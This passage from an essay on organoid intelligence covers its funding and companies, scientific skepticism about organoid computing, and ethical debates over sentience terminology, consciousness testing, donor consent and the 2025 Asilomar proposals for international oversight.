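None of these experiments was closed-loop, but *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* cites one by Robbins and colleagues that was. In it, mouse cortical organoids learned a control task, with a reinforcement learning program guiding the training. Hartung had said that repeating the Pong result with organoids would meet the basic definition of OI. The mouse experiment comes close, although the declaration is about human organoids.

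### Funding, companies and the call for a community

The workshop participants had asked governments and companies for money. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation ran a funding competition called Biocomputing through EnGINeering Organoid Intelligence, or BEGIN OI. The name suggests that the Hopkins campaign had some influence on what the agency chose to fund.

Two companies now sell access to living neurons. FinalSpark opened its Neuroplatform to outside researchers by 2023 and has given nine universities free use of it. Agarwal reports a price of $1,000 a month. Users write code that stimulates the organoids and records their response, and Liu and colleagues ran the Braille experiment this way from Bristol. In 2025 Cortical Labs, the company behind the Pong experiment, began selling the CL1, a $35,000 machine that keeps cells alive for up to six months. Customers can also use one over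 the cloud or pay the company to run the whole experiment. At a hackathon, a graduate student programmed the cells to play the shooting game *Doom*.

According to a *Wired* feature quoted in Rowlands's *AI Is Dead. Organoids Are Alive* (2026), the CL1 mainly interests researchers who want to work with neurons without having to grow them. Most customers are therefore not buying computing power. Hartung told Spichak that cloud access is a good way for scientists to get to know such systems, but they still need to run systematic experiments in person.

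Most of this work would probably have happened without the declaration. Around 2018, Guo began to wonder about using organoids to process information. Jordan and his co-founder turned to living neurons because artificial networks had disappointed them and used too much energy. Cortical Labs already had its Pong results, and Ikeuchi's experiment addresses a question in basic neuroscience, namely how much structure neural tissue needs to form working circuits.

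The Hopkins study has a much stronger link to the declaration, because Alam El Din, Smirnova, Hartung and Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs all signed the declaration and worked on the study. The workshop may have strengthened their partnership, but Kagan also co-wrote the roadmap, so the signatures were hardly decisive.

The campaign's widest effect has probably been to spread the term "organoid intelligence". Liu and colleagues, who did not sign the declaration, use it to describe their work, and so do journalists. The roadmap probably did more than the declaration here too, because it gave researchers a definition and a technical programme to cite.

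Discussion has also spread beyond the original group. In November 2025 the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca, who thinks the field has had more publicity than its results justify, hosted a meeting in Pacific Grove, California, on the ethics of organoid research. The participants were to include the computational neuroscientist Tony Zador, who doubts that the computing side of OI can work.

### Can neurons make a general-purpose computer?

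Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The New York Times that the attempt to build AI from organoids is "fundamentally misguided". He argues that neurons evolved to do specific biological tasks, and says, "I don't think brains are arbitrarily flexible." He expects that systems such as Brainoware will never match silicon.

If he is right, the efficiency argument fails even if every technical step succeeds. The brain may be efficient because evolution wired it for seeing, moving and remembering, and an organoid has the cells but lacks most of that wiring. Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that organoids lack the brain's regional organisation and complex circuits. They hope that larger organoids with sensory input will develop more of both, but nobody has shown that such organoids would suit the tasks people now use computers for.

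In the same article, Guo responds to a more practical objection, that organoids die. He calls such difficulties "typical engineering problems" and sees nothing especially challenging once the system is stable. He may be right about survival, given how long Arlotta's organoids have lived, but this doesn't answer Zador's objection, which doesn't depend on an organoid's lifespan.

The experiments so far don't settle whether Zador is right. The Pong experiment shows that neurons can adapt to a task evolution did not prepare them for, but the task is very simple. In the Braille study, the computer did just as well without the organoids when the data were clean. An organoid system would answer Zador convincingly if it beat the same computer working alone, either on accuracy or on energy use, including the energy used by the culture equipment.

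Jordan remains confident, and predicts that within ten years biocomputers will be "way more useful than quantum computers today". Hartung has become more cautious. In 2023 he and his co-authors anticipated "a revolution in biological computing", with faster decisions and lower energy use. In May 2026 he told Spichak that a biocomputer capable of learning might need several years of training, which would limit its applications. FinalSpark's organoids stay active for about 100 days at best. Hartung now expects biocomputing to help engineers design neuromorphic hardware, meaning silicon that works more like a brain. On that view, computer designers would study organoids but still use silicon for the computing.

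His laboratory has also kept working on the problem that first led him to organoids. In *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids* (2026), Mohapatra, Alam El Din and colleagues, including Hartung and Smirnova, examine how organoids could be used to test whether chemicals such as heavy metals harm learning and memory.

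## The ethical commitments and the dispute over "intelligence"

The declaration's signatories told researchers to guard against consciousness in organoids but did not say how. In the roadmap, *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova and colleagues propose a method they call embedded ethics.

### Embedded ethics and the Greely dilemma

In embedded ethics, ethicists work within a research team throughout a project instead of reviewing it from outside. Smirnova and colleagues want ethicists, researchers and members of the public to identify and analyse ethical issues together, then use their conclusions to inform later research. Researchers can explain which experiments may soon be possible, ethicists can work out what these would mean for organoids and donors, and the public can object to aims that both researchers and ethicists take for granted.

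The main advantage of embedded ethics is that an ethicist in the laboratory could raise a problem the week it appears. An ethics committee usually reviews a written plan before the work begins, but the hard questions in OI may come up halfway through, for instance if an organoid starts to retain what it has learned. The weakness is that the ethicist is less independent, relying on the team for access and perhaps for a salary. Unless someone outside the team can stop an experiment, embedded ethics depends on the researchers' goodwill.

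Outside Hopkins, Feng Guo, whose group built Brainoware, is also working with the bioethicist Insoo Hyun to consider what might happen if such systems succeed, according to The New York Times.

The roadmap also discusses the "Greely dilemma", named after the Stanford law professor Henry Greely. Scientists grow brain organoids partly because they can't ethically do the same experiments on living people. The more closely an organoid resembles a human brain, the more it can reveal about people. But the objections to experimenting on it also grow stronger, to the point that a perfect model would be off limits for the same reasons as a person.

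OI makes the dilemma harder because its researchers deliberately pursue abilities that may matter morally. Hyun told The New York Times that today's assembloids, which are organoids joined so that they form working connections, are too simple to suffer. He would worry more about "memory, and a continuity of experience", since a larger assembloid might conceivably remember pain signals and dread their return. The Pong cultures did not carry their improvement over to the next day. If Hyun is right, that scientific disappointment was ethically reassuring, but OI researchers hope to overcome the limitation.

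In their 2024 paper on the ethical, legal and social questions, Hartung and colleagues address more issues than the declaration did. They ask who would own an OI system that combines several institutions' work with proprietary technology, and how to prevent unequal access to any enhancements it makes possible. They also discuss the tension between public benefit and private profit when companies develop drugs with patients' cells. Drawing on earlier work in bioethics, they reject a strict choice between treating organoids as subjects or as objects, because an organoid is a thing people use and sell, but it also comes from a person and might one day be sentient.

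The paper mostly raises further questions, though. Its abstract concludes that a governance framework "might be needed", which is weaker than the declaration's call for discussions toward an accepted one.

### What "intelligence" and "sentience" mean

Ethicists usually use "sentience" for the capacity to have feelings, such as pain. In the roadmap's glossary, it means basic responsiveness to sensory input. By that definition, an organoid that fires in response to a pulse could count as sentient without feeling anything. Smirnova and colleagues explain that they use such words for the basic functions underlying the human abilities, and were preparing a workshop to agree on better terminology.

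The Pong experiment had already started an argument about this. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Fuat Balci and colleagues objected that the results did not justify calling the cultures intelligent or sentient. Kagan and colleagues defended their use of "sentient" in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023). Their original paper had defined sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a definition the cultures arguably met.

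The reply answers the charge of inaccuracy but not the charge of misleading people. Few readers of a headline will look up a definition, and the word's moral weight comes from its ordinary meaning. Even specialists use the word without a definition alongside. Hartung and colleagues did so in their 2024 paper, which reported, months after the objection appeared, that the Pong neurons "can learn and exhibit sentience".

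Hartung and colleagues are also inconsistent about what OI is. The roadmap contrasts OI with AI, but their 2024 paper describes OI as a movement to combine organoids with AI, and later as a radical approach to AI. Critics can reasonably complain that they don't know which claim to assess.

Michael Nestor and Richard Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, object to the term "organoid intelligence" (OI). They argue that organoids lack the anatomy, network organisation and links between sensing and movement that intelligence requires, so scientists should not yet treat OI as a distinct field. They also fear that speculation about sentience could bring unnecessary restrictions on useful medical research.

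Sergiu Pașca was blunter, telling The New York Times that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous". He was criticizing start-ups such as Biological Black Box, a Baltimore company that claims to be building "a new computing life form", but his objection also applies to the declaration's terminology.

The best answer from OI's proponents is that the name describes a research aim. Computer scientists adopted the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, long before any machine could hold a conversation, and the name did not commit them to claiming that their programs were already intelligent. Smirnova and colleagues likewise chose "OI" to stress that their approach complements AI. They also tied learning to a measurable change in response, so someone could accept their experiments while disliking the name.

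This is a fair defence of "intelligence" as the name of a field. It doesn't work for "sentience", which Kagan and colleagues attributed to actual cell cultures, because many people believe a living thing can be wronged once it is sentient. Researchers who mean only that cells respond to stimulation and adapt could say so without losing any meaning.

The organisers of Pașca's November 2025 meeting at the Asilomar conference grounds in California published their report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, in September 2026. It gives claims to have created sentience in organoids as an example of overstatement that damages the whole field, and blames publicity-seeking researchers and university press offices as well as journalists. It suggests that journal editors check how researchers describe their findings in abstracts and press releases, which might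 have caught the Pong paper's title.

### Whether an organoid could be conscious

Most researchers doubt that present organoids are conscious. According to the Asilomar Conference report, consciousness in mammals appears to need connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and current organoids lack them. Unless scientists transplant them into an animal, organoids also have no sense organs, no way to act on the world, and no body to regulate. Braingeneers' *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2025) reports that Kenneth Kosik reaches a similar conclusion but adds that future advances may call for careful ethical thought. The philosophers Croxford and Bayne argue that organoids without sensory input or motor output are not plausible candidates for consciousness.

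These arguments defend ordinary organoid research better than OI, because OI's proponents want to add several of the missing parts. A closed loop, for example, provides input and a way to act. Outside OI, Paola Arlotta's group at Harvard is giving organoids light-sensitive cells and expects the stimulation to make the organoids more complex.

Pașca's own group has joined organoids for four regions of the nervous system that carry pain signals, including the thalamus and cortex, into an assembloid. When they exposed the sensory organoid to the molecule that makes chillies hot, the signal travelled along the chain and all four regions fired in synchrony. The New York Times notes that this assembloid has no way to feel discomfort. Still, the anatomical objection is weaker for assembloids than for single organoids.

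Those who want monitoring often point to honeybees, since the largest organoids contain about as many neurons as a bee's brain, or more. In 2024 hundreds of scientists signed a declaration that there is "a realistic possibility of conscious experience" in many animals, including bees, although some researchers called the declaration premature.

However, the number of neurons is a poor guide to consciousness. A bee's neurons form a brain that evolved to run a body. Smirnova and colleagues note that bees learn to tell "same" from "different" after roughly 100 examples, and no organoid has done anything comparable. The comparison with bees is a good reason to keep monitoring organoids as they grow, but very weak evidence that a large one is conscious now.

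*Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (2025) makes a bolder argument based on development. Heart cells grown from stem cells organise themselves into tissue that starts to beat, because the structure produces the organ's main function. Brain organoids also organise themselves and reproduce many features of a developing brain, so sceptics need a reason to accept the other functions but rule out consciousness. One possible reason is that a small patch of heart tissue can beat, whereas consciousness may need several brain regions working together, though nobody knows how many or which ones.

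Hyun is most concerned about using organoids for computing. Guo's group has built phone-sized devices that each hold about six organoids wired together, and hopes to scale up to hundreds. Hyun told The New York Times that such large arrays might spontaneously gain some features of the human brain, and that if anything will support consciousness, it will be something like them. He doesn't know how anyone would recognise the threshold for consciousness.

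#### How much precaution

Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues discuss a precautionary principle. If researchers are not certain whether an organoid is conscious, and treating it as unconscious might harm it, they should treat it as conscious. This lets them turn to the more manageable question of what kinds of experience an organoid could have.

No experiment could exclude the logical possibility that a dish of skin cells, or a thermostat, is conscious. A precautionary principle triggered by logical possibility alone would apply to nearly all cell biology. Precaution should therefore require some positive reason to suspect consciousness, such as a close resemblance to an animal that probably has it or a prediction from a well-supported theory. By that standard, the case for restricting today's single organoids is weak, while a large array with sensory input and lasting memory would deserve much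 more caution. The Baltimore Declaration does not distinguish between logical possibility and well-founded suspicion when it asks researchers to guard against any possibility of even partial consciousness.

#### Testing something that cannot answer

Theories of consciousness set different criteria, so an organoid could meet those of one theory but not the others. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a system's parts work as a unified whole. Global workspace theory ties it to information being broadcast across the brain, and higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states.

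In *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, Owen, Huang and Duclos (2023) applied three theories to organoids, including global workspace theory. That theory predicts that in people, a stimulus strong enough to enter awareness sets off activity across much of the brain, while a weaker one has only a local effect. Researchers could look for a similar jump in an organoid, but a positive result would be hard to interpret, because organoids already fire in synchronised bursts and, in people, a seizure can spread across the brain and cause unconsciousness.

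In November 2026 Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France proposed an experimental framework for testing whether organoids are conscious. Their proposal appeared in a special issue of *Neuron* on brain organoids. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, reports that Melloni does not believe present organoids are conscious, but thinks the technology is moving fast enough that scientists should work out now how to test them. She thinks such tests are possible even though nobody can ask an organoid what it thinks or feels.

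Any such framework is hard to calibrate. Researchers trust a marker of consciousness in people because they can compare it with what people report, and they extend it to animals partly on the basis of behaviour. They can't do either with an organoid in a dish, though a test might still help them decide which organoids need more care, even if it can't show whether they feel anything.

### What donors agree to

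Every human organoid starts with cells from a donor, or from an embryo that prospective parents donated after fertility treatment. The interview study that Debra Mathews presented at the workshop recommended that donors renew their consent, and OI shows why they might need to. Someone who gave skin cells for medical research ten years ago could hardly have expected that a company might use them to build a computer.

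Consent forms for stem cell research tend to be broad, which leaves researchers free to use the cells in ways the donor never considered. Participants at Asilomar identified several uses that might trouble people who are otherwise happy to donate:

- growing brain tissue in particular
- transplanting that tissue into animals
- using it for computing, which some donors may object to on religious grounds or as an affront to the dignity of human brain tissue

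Some donors may also worry that an organoid could keep their memories or part of their identity. The Asilomar Conference report calls this scientifically implausible, but participants weren't sure how a consent process should handle this worry.

They did not agree on the best form of consent. Asking about every possible use would burden donors and could delay valuable research, while a vague consent form does little to protect a donor's autonomy. Asking donors to renew their consent would remove the need to predict every use in advance, but only if laboratories can still trace them. It also leaves open what happens to existing organoids when a donor refuses.

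Hartung and colleagues discuss an alternative called "consent for governance", in which donors agree to a system for supervising future uses instead of approving each one. This seems better suited to a field whose uses keep changing. But it requires a supervisory system that donors have reason to trust, and nobody has built one for OI.

### The call for international oversight

In a commentary published in *Science* four days before the Asilomar meeting, Pașca, Arlotta, Hyun, Melloni, Greely and 12 others called for continuing international oversight. Unlike most of the declaration's authors, they were not promoting a computing programme. Pașca wanted oversight to be based on what organoids are rather than on fears or hopes about them.

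About 70 people then met at Asilomar from 10 to 12 November 2025, with money from the Dana Foundation and Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. They included patient advocates, legal scholars, editors from *Nature*, *Science* and *Neuron*, and the director of the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative. None of the declaration's 43 signatories is on the attendee list. The bioethicist Jeremy Sugarman represented Johns Hopkins. Guo and the companies that sell access to living neurons were also absent, but Tony Zador, who considers organoid computing misguided, spoke on a panel.

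The Asilomar meeting was a more independent source of ethical advice than the 2022 workshop, but participants discussed biocomputing without its main advocates. The Asilomar Conference report calls current OI work "highly preliminary" and treats it as one application among several. Participants considered the welfare of animals that receive human brain tissue a more immediate concern than the welfare of organoids in a dish.

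Existing oversight has gaps. University committees review one project at a time and can't see where the whole field is heading. Embedded ethics has the same limit. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines require researchers to report organoid work in a dish but not to have it reviewed, however complex the organoid. The society has substantially revised those guidelines only three times in 18 years. One working group at Asilomar pointed out that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is under way, because there is no central record.

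Participants broadly agreed that a new system should monitor the field, bring the different groups together regularly, write practical guidance, advise local review committees and involve the public. These functions go well beyond the declaration's ethical paragraph but leave some of the same questions open.

| The declaration's request | Asilomar proposals | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for possible consciousness | Compare organoids with simple animals; track sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs of internal representations; define triggers for mandatory review | Where to set the triggers |
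| Discuss an accepted ethical framework | Draft usable guidelines within a two-to-three-year process | Why researchers would comply |
| Involve all relevant stakeholders | Hold regular forums, with more patients, companies and regions represented | Who chooses the members, and to whom they answer |
| Take account of public values | Study public attitudes and hold deliberative forums | Who pays, and how much influence the results have |
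| Consider cell donors' rights and interests | Write guidance on consent for new uses, including computing | How specific consent should be |

The Asilomar Conference report's most important advance on the declaration is the idea of a review trigger, a combination of size, complexity and function that would oblige researchers to seek approval. The report leaves the thresholds to a parallel academic discussion, however, and recommends that work on the guidelines generally not wait for it. This is sensible for donor consent and animal welfare, where guidance can help now, but for OI it postpones the most important question, which is when research should require approval.

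Including "all relevant stakeholders" is also harder than either document suggests. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* describes the concerns of Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, who attended the meeting. About 27% of autistic people have profound autism, with an IQ below 50, little or no speech and a need for constant care. They can't speak for themselves in these discussions, and organisers often don't count their parents as stakeholders because the parents lack first-hand experience of autism. Yet organoid researchers frequently study autism, so these families have a lot at stake. At Asilomar, patient advocates said they did not want the research to slow down.

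Participants did not settle whether to create a new organisation or work through existing ones such as the World Health Organization, UNESCO or the stem cell society. A new body could concentrate on organoids but would start without money or a reputation, while the existing ones have other priorities. Most working groups preferred guidance to binding rules. Journals could help enforce the guidance by requiring proof of an ethics review, and funders could do so by making grants conditional on compliance, but the details remain undeveloped. Melloni and some of her colleagues appear to want more than guidance, since Weiler reports that they are campaigning for an international body to regulate organoid research.
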